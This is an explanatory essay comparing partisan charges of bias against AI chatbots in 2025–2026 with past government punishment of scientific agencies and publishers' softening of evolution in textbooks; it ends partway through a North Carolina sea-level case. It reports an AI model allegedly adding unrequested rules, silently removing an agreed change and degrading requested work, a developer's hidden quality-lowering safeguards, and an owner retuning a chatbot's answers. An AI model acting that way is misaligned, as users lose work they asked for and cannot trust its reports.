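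White supremacist groups have used "white pride" as a slogan for decades, so a model trained on published text will associate the phrase with them. Readers who know that history may find the answers unremarkable, but readers who take the words literally will see Claude condemning one group's pride and praising two others'. The one-word limit kept Claude from explaining the difference. Musk owns both the platform where the screenshot spread and a chatbot that competes with Claude.

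### Vance's speech of 1 December 2026

Vice President JD Vance made the fullest version of the charge at Samford University, a Baptist-affiliated college in Birmingham, Alabama. His party had just suffered a historic midterm defeat, and he was weighing a presidential campaign, according to PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026).

Vance told an audience at a Christian college that, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", the creators of virtually every powerful model were "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". Unless the public could hold these developers to account, he said, "they will embed their worldview into every search, every chat", and filter what people see. Webindia123 carried an Indian news agency's account of his remarks in *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive,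 secular views* (2026). Vance called this a threat to free speech that was already present, unlike the loss of jobs to robots. By calling the developers secular as well as progressive, he extended the charge from party politics to religion.

The speech combined a claim about developers' opinions with a claim about their products, but the first could be true without the second. Employees of a mostly liberal company could build a model that treats both parties fairly, and a model's agreement with scientists on climate comes largely from the text it learned from. Tests do often place mainstream chatbots left of centre, though the result depends on the test. Vance's argument about power doesn't depend on either claim. A few companies now influence what hundreds of millions of people read, and it is fair to ask whom they answer to.

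As one example, Vance said that Claude had recently altered a home security system to stop it reporting an intruder's race or gender. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a comparison of the coverage, notes that news outlets repeated this without further detail. It is therefore unclear who the homeowner was, what they had asked Claude to do, and whether Claude made the change on its own initiative.

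A better-documented complaint of the same sort had circulated the week before. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, was using Claude to write software that would filter people by race and estimated IQ. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Kozloski wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had deliberately spoiled the IQ model. In the records Kozloski posted, Claude seemed to agree to add the race policy, then took it out without saying so.

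Anthropic's spokesman, Edwin Wee Arbus, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. Some of the reports looked to him like "overcaution", in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it made for itself during a long task. Users had some reason to doubt him, because in June 2026 Anthropic had released a model with hidden safeguards that lowered the quality of its help on certain AI research. The company apologised after an outcry.

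Claude might plausibly do what Vance describes, but there is no public evidence that it did. If it did, the homeowner would have a legitimate complaint, since a description of an intruder is useful to the police and Claude should at least have mentioned the change. But that would be a failure to follow instructions, which is quite different from a developer filtering the answer to "every question".

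News outlets then repeated the charge. Kozloski's story had already reached the conservative site RedState, where Becker (2026), in *'Sabotage': Matchmaker Runs People's Love Interests Through Claude AI*, called the results alarming. Within hours of the speech, Zimmermann (2026), in *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*, put the threat to free speech in the Washington Examiner's headline. By the next day, the Houston talk radio station KTRH had used stronger language in *Biased Bots* (2026), whose full headline said that the vice president was warning about "AI indoctrination". Semblen had by then counted 29 articles and posts about the speech from 18 sources. Someone who read only the headlines would have seen the charge of indoctrination but no example of a wrong answer.

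Critics focused on the exemption for Musk. In *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Molloy (2026) described Musk as "the one guy who's been caught doing it". The evidence for this is strong. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for what he called an idiotic response and promised to fix it in the morning. According to Brookings, the version released the next day answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", a concern Musk has often voiced.

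Vance described the danger that unaccountable owners would build their worldview into a model's answers. Musk's politics don't prevent this, and Grok is the clearest public case of it. In fairness to Vance, the exception as worded was about who is secular and progressive, and Musk is neither in the usual sense.

### Complaints from the left

Many on the left similarly fear that companies will tilt their models to the right to get federal contracts, permits and light regulation. Brookings lists some of the gestures that feed this suspicion. Mark Zuckerberg apologised for "too much censorship" at Meta, Tim Cook of Apple gave Trump a plaque set in gold, and Amazon paid $40 million to license a documentary about Melania Trump. In the summer of 2025 the Democratic senator Ed Markey urged the leading AI companies to resist the administration's campaign against "woke AI", which gave Democrats a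 cue from their own party too.

In trying to calm one camp, Anthropic gave the other a reason to distrust it. In October 2025, after officials and investors close to Trump had attacked the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on its relations with the government. He stressed that Anthropic had "publicly praised President Trump's AI Action Plan" and held a $200 million agreement with the Department of War. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that Amodei "directly grovels to Trump".

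Brookings researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots in the autumn of 2025 and found no sign that the mainstream ones, apart from Grok, had moved right to suit Washington. People on the left feared that companies might shift their chatbots this way under pressure, but on this evidence most had not yet done so.

The complaints about Grok are better founded. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its system prompt. In July it praised Hitler, which both Republicans and Democrats condemned. After these events, many on the left had made up their minds about Grok, even though it also gave accurate answers on climate and vaccines that annoyed Musk's own supporters. People on the left can overlook accurate answers from a source they distrust as easily as people on the right can.

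In early 2026 activists launched QuitGPT, a campaign asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. They objected mainly that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had donated $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. They also objected that the immigration enforcement agency ICE was screening job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model. The actor Mark Ruffalo promoted the campaign. It grew after OpenAI agreed at the end of February to supply the Pentagon. The organisers said that more than a million people had taken part, counting those who had only signed up or shared the appeal.

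Like the Trump supporters in Zhang's experiment, the campaigners were reacting to the political acts of the people behind a source. They were not accusing ChatGPT of giving conservative answers. A boycott over a donation is an ordinary use of consumer power, and someone can join one and still trust what ChatGPT writes about vaccines. But Zhang's results suggest that for some people, disapproving of such political acts also lowers trust in the source's information.

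On the right, anyone who already suspected Claude of political bias could likewise count the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic as confirmation, although the dispute was about the terms of a contract. Anthropic had asked for two exceptions to the military's use of Claude, which its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gave as "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons". Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

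### What each party thinks of AI companies

Polls show that Republicans think better of AI companies than Democrats do, the opposite of what we would expect if the charge of "woke AI" had persuaded voters. In May, The Washington Times (2026) reported the results of the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in America. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Republicans also rated Nvidia, Meta and X higher than Democrats did. Anthropic, included for the first time, had a gap of 1 point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

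In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. The Washington Times wrote that Democrats "have almost no favorable view" of AI companies, a much stronger claim than those figures support.

People judge a company on more than its chatbot's answers. Republicans may be responding to Trump's enthusiasm for the AI industry, and Democrats to seeing its executives at the White House. A Republican could admire OpenAI as a business and still think ChatGPT leans left. So the poll doesn't refute Vance's claim about the models, though it suggests that the claim has influenced Republican voters less than the administration's general support for AI has.

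Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania compared public views of AI and science by asking a national sample of adults about scientists' credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct themselves, and benefit to society. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, people saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. Yet Republicans and Democrats disagreed less about AI scientists than about climate scientists. Dror Walter, the lead author, concluded that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet".

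That paper appeared in June 2025, a month before Trump's executive order and well before QuitGPT or Vance's speech. The parties took about ten years to divide on climate, and a poll taken early in that period would also have found them close together.

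## How governments have punished institutions for unwelcome findings

Once politicians have persuaded their supporters that a public body is biased, those in office can dismiss its head, cut its budget, abolish it, or pass a law that sets aside its conclusions. Governments of the left and the right have used these powers. In these cases, the disputed finding was usually sound, but critics often had a fair complaint about something else, and other disputes usually influenced the outcome.

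### Dismissal

In 1953 the Eisenhower administration tried to remove Allen Astin, director of the US National Bureau of Standards, over a car battery additive called AD-X2. Jess Ritchie, a Californian entrepreneur, sold the additive, a packet of salts, as a way to revive failing batteries. The historian Martin (2025) recounts that the bureau's scientists tested AD-X2 repeatedly, once in collaboration with Ritchie, and found no effect. In February 1953 the Post Office issued a fraud order that barred Ritchie's company from doing business by mail.

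Sinclair Weeks, the new secretary of commerce, had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He got the Post Office to suspend its order, and in late March one of his officials asked Astin to resign. Weeks complained that the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place".

Scientific societies organised a protest within days, and scores of the bureau's technical staff threatened to leave. On 17 April Weeks agreed that Astin could stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests. In October the academy upheld both the tests and the bureau's conduct, and Astin remained director until he retired in 1969. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, the bureau's official history, describes this as full reinstatement. But Ritchie won too when the Post Office dropped the fraud order because it couldn't prove he meant to deceive anyone. It also cited a Senate committee's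 view that nobody had settled whether AD-X2 worked.

The senators reasonably asked why so many experienced mechanics kept buying a useless product. The bureau's scientists had a good answer, which was that the instructions told users to clean the battery posts, top up the fluid and charge slowly, and those steps can revive a weak battery without any salts. Astin didn't offer this explanation at the hearings because he would speak only to what he knew for certain.

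David Nutt was sacked as chair of Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs and was not reinstated. In January 2009, the Labour government had moved cannabis up to class B, the middle category of British drug law, against the council's advice. In a lecture that July, Nutt said the risk of psychosis from cannabis was fairly small. He also cited a 2007 paper in which he and colleagues had ranked alcohol as more harmful than most class B drugs, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*.

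The lecture's hosts published it in late October, and Alan Johnson, the Home Secretary, dismissed Nutt the same week. Corbyn (2009) notes in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* that Johnson's predecessor had already reprimanded Nutt for his remarks. Johnson argued that Nutt could not be a government adviser and also campaign against government policy. That is a fair point about an adviser's role, since Nutt had criticised the government's decision on cannabis as well as describing the evidence, but it doesn't address whether he was right about the drug.

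Corbyn (2009) reported in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* that two council members had resigned by the following week and that the government had ordered an inquiry into the council. Other members resigned later. Ministers kept cannabis in class B, but in 2010 they adopted written principles that recognise advisers' academic freedom. Nutt founded an independent committee on drugs with private money the same year.

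On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, on the day the bureau published a weak jobs report. He said the numbers were "rigged", as quoted in the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. The report also sharply lowered the figures for the previous two months. Such revisions are routine because the bureau publishes its first estimate before all surveyed employers have replied. Nobody produced evidence of rigging, though critics could fairly say that the early estimates had become too rough to rely on.

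Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, describes what happened next. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at the bureau since 2015. Hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing. It has continued to publish bad news, including months of job losses, and there is no sign that anyone has manipulated the data.

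However, the bureau has become less able to do its work. At the start of 2026, more than a third of its senior posts were vacant. It had shrunk the sample of prices behind the inflation rate and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown left the country without a monthly unemployment rate for the first time, in October 2025. These losses came from mass layoffs, resignations, the shutdown and years of tight budgets under both parties, rather than from the firing.

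### Cutting the budget

In December 1994 the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), a small US health agency, published guidelines on back pain. Its press release, *New Practice Guidelines for Acute Low Back Problems* (1994), recommended nonprescription painkillers and mild exercise for most cases. The expert panel had found little evidence for surgery as a first treatment. According to The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR*, surgeons feared that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would restrict payment for back operations and that private insurers would follow.

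Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR low back guideline is obsolete says Richard Deyo MD* quotes Deyo, who worked on the guidelines, as saying that the panel's conclusion about spinal fusion "triggered a well-organized letter writing campaign to Congress". Republicans had just taken control of the House and were looking for programmes to cut, and many associated AHCPR with President Clinton's failed health reform. The House Budget Committee put the agency on a list of 140 programmes to eliminate.

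The agency survived, but its budget fell from $163 million in 1995 to about $125 million in 1996. The Incidental Economist puts the cut at around 20%, which is closer than the claim in Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR undergoes reconstructive surgery* that Congress halved the budget. In April 1996 the agency announced that it would stop writing guidelines.

Some criticism of the guidelines was fair. Sarah Jaggar of the General Accounting Office, which audits programmes for Congress, testified in July 1995 that users praised the agency's thorough reviews of evidence but considered the guidelines too long and sometimes vague (Jaggar 1995, *Practice Guidelines*). One doctor said that a full guideline took about five hours to read. The depression guideline ran to 327 pages, compared with 44 for a version that a large health plan had written for its own doctors.

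In 1999 Congress reauthorised the agency with overwhelming support and renamed it, dropping the word "policy", according to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003). By 2002 its budget was almost $299 million. The agency had regained its money after giving up its guidelines, a contentious part of its work that had taken only about $6 million of the 1995 budget.

Congress took a more targeted approach to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In 1993, CDC-funded researchers reported that having a gun at home was associated with a higher risk of being killed there. The National Rifle Association accused the agency of promoting gun control. House Republicans tried and failed to defund the CDC's whole injury centre, which cost $46 million a year. ASIS International's *A Dearth of Gun Data* (2016) describes Representative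 Jay Dickey's alternative, which was to remove the $2.6 million the centre had used for gun research.

Dickey also added a sentence to the 1996 spending bill saying that no CDC money for injury prevention "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". The Dickey Amendment didn't forbid research, but officials treated it as if it did. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* (Betz, Ranney and Wintemute, 2016) describes a chilling effect that nearly ended federal funding for studies of gun injuries. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the injury centre until his dismissal in 1999, told the radio programme Here & Now that funding cuts had reduced gun research by 90%, according to WHYY's *How the NRA worked to stifle gun violence research*. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that publications on gun violence began a decade-long decline around 2000.

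Some dispute this account. Lott (2019), an economist who has long argued against gun control, told a House committee that academics "were only too willing to claim that they need more funding". *Taxpayer-Funded Advocacy* (2021), published by the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, points out that researchers kept publishing. They did so with money from other sources, but they published less.

The NRA also had some reason to distrust the injury centre. In 1994 Rosenberg said that Americans should come to see guns as they had come to see cigarettes, which were now "dirty, deadly, and banned". Those words described smoking, but a gun owner could reasonably doubt that an official who wanted guns seen in the same way would commission neutral research.

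Dickey changed his mind. In December 2015 he wrote to Congress that others had distorted his intention and that research could have continued without infringing gun owners' rights. Four years later Congress approved $25 million for this research, split equally between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* that the two agencies together awarded an average of about $50 million a year from 2020 to 2022. The researchers call this support precarious and mention recent proposals to eliminate it.

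### Abolishing the post

Anne Glover, a Scottish microbiologist, became chief scientific adviser to the president of the European Commission, José Manuel Barroso, in early 2012. She said publicly that scientists agreed genetically modified crops were safe, as the major scientific academies had also concluded. In July 2014 Greenpeace and eight other groups asked the incoming president, Jean-Claude Juncker, to scrap her post.

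In their letter *The position of Chief Scientific Advisor to the President* (2014), Muilerman, Then and colleagues called Glover's statements on the crops one-sided, but they wrote more about the post itself, which they thought gave one person too much influence. They had tried to find out what Barroso asked Glover and what she told him, but learned nothing. Corporate Europe Observatory's *EFSA's director thinks Juncker does not need a Chief Scientific Adviser* (2014) adds that a single adviser working in secret could bypass the EU's existing system for assessing scientific evidence. The complaint about secrecy was fair, because outside scientists can't check secret advice.

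Dozens of scientific organisations and hundreds of people defended the post. Juncker had told a British member of the European Parliament in July that he would keep it, but by September he had gone quiet, according to Science|Business' *Juncker axes EU chief science adviser role*. In November the Commission confirmed that the post no longer existed.

The campaign's effect is unclear. Juncker was reorganising the whole bureau of advisers to which Glover belonged, and some Commission officials and member states had opposed her post from the start. Pielke (2015), in *The future of science advice in Europe*, argues that the post had always been largely symbolic. Glover began with a staff of two and waited 51 days for her first face-to-face meeting with Barroso. When she asked the Commission's departments to name contacts for her office, they mostly ignored her.

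In 2015 the European Commission appointed a group of seven scientific advisers, who publish their opinions. This addressed much of the campaigners' complaint about secrecy and concentrated influence. In 2018 the group said that the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms were no longer fit for purpose, which was not the advice on crops that the campaigners wanted.

### Overriding advice by law

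In November 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that grades preventive care, advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties. Screening saves fewer lives at that age than later and produces many false alarms. The agency from the back-pain dispute, by then renamed, funded and staffed the panel.

Congress was then writing the Affordable Care Act, which would require insurers to cover any service the panel graded A or B. The panel had given mammograms for women under 50 a C. Radiologists lobbied against using the new advice in the bill, and Republicans said the advice showed what Democratic health reform would bring. President Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, also rejected it, telling women to "keep doing what you have been doing for years" (The Washington Times, 2009).

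The Senate voted 61 to 39 to protect coverage of mammograms. It also accepted, without a recorded vote, an amendment from Republican senator David Vitter that set aside the recommendations "issued in or around November 2009", as Good Morning America reported. The health department instead based coverage on the panel's 2002 advice. Vitter then asked the department to remove the 2009 advice from its website, according to American Medical News (2010).

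The panel's chair, Ned Calonge, admitted in testimony that the panel had explained itself badly (Diagnostic Imaging, *Senate OKs mammo mandate; preventive services chief says message was distorted*). The panel reworded its advice within weeks to make clear that women in their forties should decide for themselves. The dispute was also partly about values, because no trial can determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one death.

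The law changed what insurers had to pay for, but not the panel's members or methods. In 2015 the panel issued almost the same advice in draft. In 2024, after reviewing newer evidence, it recommended screening every two years from age 40.

### Replacing the vaccine advisers

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime vaccine critic, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on who should receive vaccines. He said conflicts of interest had destroyed public trust in the committee. Members' ties to drug companies are a legitimate concern, and the committee had rules for declaring them and abstaining from votes. Kennedy removed every member, whether or not they had such ties.

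Kovac (2026) notes in *RFK, Jr. is turning his attention to another vital health advisory group* that the replacements include vaccination sceptics. In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending that every baby receive hepatitis B vaccine at birth. Several states led by Democrats had already formed alliances to issue their own vaccine advice. Parents in different states could therefore hear different official recommendations, and supporters of each party had public health authorities they were inclined to trust.

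Kennedy has since changed the membership of the panel that gave the mammogram advice. Control of the panel is valuable because the law makes its grades binding on insurers, and the Supreme Court confirmed his authority over it in June 2025. *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members* (Gleeson, 2026) reports that he appointed the eight nearly four months after dismissing the panel's two vice chairs. The panel has 16 seats and hadn't met for a year, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026).

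Replacing advisers can affect an institution's conclusions more than dismissing its director would. The battery test results would have been the same if Weeks had got rid of Astin, and the labour bureau's staff kept producing figures by the same methods after McEntarfer left. An advisory committee mainly provides its members' judgement, so a minister can change the advice by choosing new members.

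| Lever | Case | Unwelcome finding | Main objectors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Bureau of Standards, 1953 | A battery additive didn't work | Its seller, the commerce secretary | Director reinstated, but the seller stayed in business |
| Dismissal | David Nutt, 2009 | Cannabis less harmful than alcohol | Labour ministers | Never reinstated; drug law unchanged |
| Dismissal | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | Weak job growth | President Trump | Career economist now in charge; bureau short of senior staff |
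| Dismissal of a whole panel | CDC vaccine committee, 2025 | Routine vaccines recommended | Health secretary | New members changed some advice |
| Budget | AHCPR, 1995 | Little evidence for early back surgery | Surgeons, House Republicans | Guidelines ended; agency later grew |
| Budget | CDC gun research, 1996 | Guns at home linked to more killings | NRA, House Republicans | Two lean decades, then partial recovery |
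| Abolition | EU chief scientific adviser, 2014 | Genetically modified crops safe | Environmental groups | Post ended; a group of seven replaced it |
| Override by law | Mammogram advice, 2009 | Little net benefit from routine screening before 50 | Radiologists, both parties | Insurers followed older advice; panel kept working |

### What protected the survivors

Scientists' support helped Astin, but Glover also had strong support and still lost her post. One difference is that the government needed the Bureau of Standards, whose technical staff could harm its work by leaving if Astin was dismissed, while the Commission's departments had barely used Glover's office. Economists and investors depend on the labour bureau's figures, and their worries, along with opposition from some Republicans, made Antoni harder to confirm. AHCPR had weaker allies. Jaggar's interviews suggested that primary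 care doctors didn't widely use its early guidelines, while the surgeons who objected had their incomes at stake.

Outside review let Weeks back down with dignity. He had agreed to let Astin stay before the academy reached its verdict, so the promise of a review helped Astin keep his job more than the findings did. The findings also didn't restore the fraud order. Jaggar passed on users' praise for AHCPR's methods to Congress during the budget fight, but it didn't save the agency's guidelines.

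Fixed terms protected almost none of these officials. McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the law allows a president to end it early. Glover's job was tied to Barroso's presidency and ended with it. A fixed term can protect an official only if the law also restricts the reasons for dismissal.

The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US justice department, paid for some gun research throughout the years when the CDC did not, but with a different focus. It tends to fund work on policing and crime. Among the studies Lin and colleagues examined, only 7% of those it funded dealt with suicide, compared with 57% of those funded by health agencies. Suicides account for more than half of American gun deaths.

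The labour bureau's routines may have mattered more than any of these. Career staff compile the jobs figures by published methods, and the commissioner can't simply order a better number. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it in advance with the supporting research. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that a plan to strip job protections from about 50,000 federal employees could cover the statisticians. If it does, a president could pressure the people who compile the figures as well as the commissioner.

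### The cases nobody remembers

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often governments punish a finding. AHCPR's record is a rough check. The agency had published 16 guidelines by July 1995, and Jaggar gave just two examples of groups objecting to a recommendation. Some eye surgeons disliked the one on cataracts, and a maker of spinal-fusion devices disliked the one on back pain. Only the back-pain guideline set off a campaign that threatened the agency. The labour bureau has published monthly jobs figures for decades, many of them bad for the sitting president, and Trump was the first president to dismiss a commissioner over one.

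The record also leaves out institutions that gave way before anyone punished them. When a textbook publisher drops a sentence about evolution to avoid a dispute, there is no dismissal or budget cut to record. Even the Dickey Amendment worked mainly in this way. Congress took less than 6% of the injury centre's budget, and much of the remaining effect came from officials' caution about a vague sentence. Even rare punishment may therefore influence what many institutions are willing to publish.

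### How an AI company differs from a public agency

A chatbot's owner has the closest equivalent to Weeks's power over Astin. A minister cannot dismiss the head of OpenAI or Anthropic, and Congress doesn't set the companies' budgets. Officials can still withhold contracts, open investigations or write new rules, but a company with millions of paying customers can survive losing the government's business. Its many sources of income give it a protection against lost funding that the CDC's gun researchers lacked.

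Those customers can also leave. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's answer on crime can switch to Grok in a minute, whereas people who dislike the official US unemployment rate have no other official rate to turn to. A company may give up an accurate answer to keep its customers, even if no official has asked it to.

American speech law also treats public institutions and private companies differently. The First Amendment gives little protection to what public employees say as part of their jobs, and a government may generally choose its own advisers and what research to fund. It has much less freedom to punish a private company for its opinions. In 2024, in a case the NRA brought against a New York regulator, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce businesses into cutting ties with a group because of its views. It is less certain that a chatbot's answers count as the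 company's speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to say that they do. The law also leaves owners free to change the answers themselves. When Musk had xAI revise Grok after an answer he disliked, nobody inside the company had the kind of outside support that saved Astin.

An agency also has time to prepare for a controversial report. It can check the evidence, choose the wording and line up supporters, and its critics have a single document to examine. The National Academy of Sciences could review the AD-X2 tests because the bureau had run a limited number of them and kept records. A chatbot answers millions of questions, often with slightly different wording each time, so reviewers can only test a sample. If it answered 10 million political questions a day and got 99.9% of them right, it would still give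 10,000 bad answers, and a screenshot of any one of them could start a scandal.

The number of answers also makes it easier to change them quietly. If the labour bureau altered its method to produce a more welcome unemployment rate, economists could compare the new figure with a long published series. A developer can change a system prompt overnight, and a user who gets a softer answer the next day may have no earlier answer to compare it with.

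## How publishers and planners softened what they said

An institution that expects trouble over a finding can leave it out, ask a narrower question that avoids it, or print an opposing view beside it. AI developers can do the same with a model's answers, but old textbooks, planning reports and newspapers are easier to compare than those answers.

### Evolution in American textbooks

In July 1925 a jury in Dayton, Tennessee, convicted John Scopes, a young teacher, of breaking a new state law against teaching that humans descended from animals. In *Effects of the Scopes Trial* (1974), Judith Grabiner and Peter Miller argued that supporters of evolution had not won the argument, though many thought they had, and newspapers across the country had mocked the trial. Grabiner and Miller examined the biology textbooks that schools used in the years after the trial. Among the most widely used, only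 one had "evolution" in its index, and that page contained quotations from the Bible.

George Hunter, who wrote the textbook Scopes had used, also revised it because he hoped to keep selling it, according to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Reflections on the Debate*. His 1926 version played down evolution and dropped the word from the index, but kept an account of Darwin's life.

In much of the South and West, a state board chose the textbooks for all public schools, so a publisher could lose a whole state's business in one decision. The historian Adam Shapiro explains in 15 Minute History's *Darwinism and the Scopes Monkey Trial* that states created this system to get bulk discounts and end bribery by textbook companies, not to control what children learned. But it also allowed the boards to demand changes to the books.

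*Morons, Monkeys and Morality* (Wilson, 1974) recounts that within three months of the Scopes trial, the Texas State Textbook Commission, chaired by Governor Miriam Ferguson, ordered publishers to revise or remove "all objectionable features" of science textbooks. The commission had three chapters on evolution cut from Truman Moon's *Biology for Beginners* and had "evolution" changed to "development" in other books. One member also wanted "evolution" removed from the dictionary, but the commission decided that the dictionary wasn't really a state textbook. Publishers responded by printing one edition for Texas and other Southern states and another for the rest of the country.

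Some changes came before both the order and the trial. In 1924, a portrait of Louis Pasteur replaced the one of Darwin that had opened Moon's book, according to Textbook History, Ronald Ladouceur's website about old biology textbooks. Shapiro says lobbying had already made most of the newer books on offer that year less confrontational about evolution. Tennessee still had Hunter's 1914 book in 1925 only because the governor had put off an expensive new adoption until after an election.

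Publishers could satisfy a buyer with very small changes. The Iroquois Publishing Company published Arthur Clement's *Living Things* in 1924 and reissued it a year later. Textbook History compares the two editions and finds that Clement removed "evolution" from the index and rewrote 14 lines of a short biography of Darwin, cutting a reference to the *Origin of Species*. The book still included natural selection and eugenics, the programme of "improving" humanity by controlling who has children. Texas bought copies of the 1932 reprint.

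### How much really disappeared

Ladouceur argues that the loss of evolution coverage in textbooks was small and temporary. He reviewed 80 textbooks published between 1907 and 1969 and ranked the priority each gave to evolution. Textbook History reports that this priority fell sharply in the years before the Scopes trial, returned to its earlier level by 1935, dipped again between about 1945 and 1955, and then rose.

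Ladouceur reached a different conclusion from Grabiner and Miller partly because he didn't mark a book down for using a synonym for "evolution". By 1933 Moon's book had replaced the word with "racial development" but gave the subject more pages. Ladouceur reports an increase from 16 pages to 35 in one article and from 17 to 68 in another. He also judged that Hunter's 1926 book had the same content as the 1914 version. Counting index entries therefore exaggerates what pupils lost.

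His ranking has weaknesses too, because it rests on one person's judgement and gives every edition equal weight however many copies it sold. Textbook History (2009) attributes the dip of the 1950s almost entirely to *Modern Biology*, the successor to Moon's book. But *Modern Biology* had about half the market, and its 1956 edition left out human evolution. The publisher of its main rival then cut its own material on human evolution in 1959. A bestseller that leaves out human evolution can affect more pupils than a dozen books that cover it but that few schools buy. A researcher who reads only national editions will also miss the chapters that Texas removed.

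Gerald Skoog of Texas Tech University counted the words on evolution in 102 textbooks published between 1900 and 1982. Ladouceur reread Skoog's earlier work and was surprised that their results largely agreed. Both found that coverage grew over the first half of the century and declined in the 1950s. Skoog also noticed changes of tone. Heard (1982) reported in *Attention to Evolution in Textbooks Decreasing, Study Says* that the 1938 edition of one textbook said nobody had found "a single fact to disprove the theory of evolution". The 1954 edition said only that biologists agreed that plants and animals had changed and were still changing. The later sentence is accurate but doesn't show pupils how strong the evidence was.

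Shapiro's objection is about what caused the dispute. *Biology Textbooks and the Decentering of the Scopes Trial* (Trollinger, 2015) summarises his argument that opposition to evolution grew out of quarrels over schooling. The new biology textbooks promoted a view of society designed for pupils in Northern cities, and compulsory high school then brought those books to the rural South. Some of their content deserved criticism, since Hunter's 1914 book ranked the human races and recommended eugenics. But Ladouceur finds little evidence that the campaigners objected to eugenics, and *Living Things* kept it. Shapiro's account helps explain why parents were angry, and it is compatible with the claim that publishers gave way to them.

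### The return of evolution, and a second retreat

For about thirty years hardly anyone argued about the textbooks. According to a history published by NCSE, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, both sides thought they had won. Supporters of evolution thought so because biology was progressing, and opponents because children in their local schools learned little about evolution.

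After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans worried that their science teaching had fallen behind. Christianity Today's *Creationists Are Gaining Some Ground in Textbook Battle* (1982) reports that the National Science Foundation gave $7 million to the Biological Sciences Curriculum Study (BSCS) to create modern courses. The group produced three textbooks that covered evolution throughout, and commercial publishers sold them. Because federal money had paid for the writing, the publishers took less risk. BSCS books made up 16 of the 102 in Skoog's sample but contained 39% of the words on evolution and related topics. Competition also helped, since *Modern Biology* restored human evolution in 1960, before the BSCS books reached schools.

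In the 1970s, coverage of evolution shrank again. Time's *Putting Darwin Back in the Dock* reported that one textbook's section on Darwin's life went from 1,373 words to 45 between 1974 and 1977. Skoog blamed pressure from opponents of evolution. William Mayer, the former head of BSCS, told Heard that his group had made its own cuts to fit new material on human genetics, not because of pressure. The publisher of *Modern Biology* similarly pointed out that the book's 1977 edition was 100 pages shorter.

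An outsider can test these explanations by comparing the old and new editions, searching for the subject under other names as well as its own. They can then measure how much the coverage of an uncontroversial topic, such as photosynthesis, changed. If photosynthesis lost a tenth of its words and evolution lost half, a shortage of space can't be the whole reason. Where publishers print regional editions, comparing those is a better test, because the science is the same and only the customers differ.

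Publishers have also made cuts to please the left. In *The Language Police* (2003), the education historian Diane Ravitch collected guidelines that publishers and test companies gave their writers. Some discouraged pictures of old people with walking sticks or mothers cooking dinner, because campaigners considered these stereotypes. The motive was more sympathetic, but a child who saw only the approved pictures would get a less accurate idea of how people live.

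### A shorter forecast in North Carolina

In March 2010 a panel of scientists advising North Carolina's Coastal Resources Commission, which regulates building along the shore, projected that the sea would rise between 15 and 55 inches by 2100 and recommended that planners prepare for 39 inches (about a metre). NC-20, a group representing business and local government interests in the state's 20 coastal counties, feared that the figure would stop development and lower land values. Its members argued that tide gauges showed a much slower rise and that the scientists were relying on an acceleration that might never happen.

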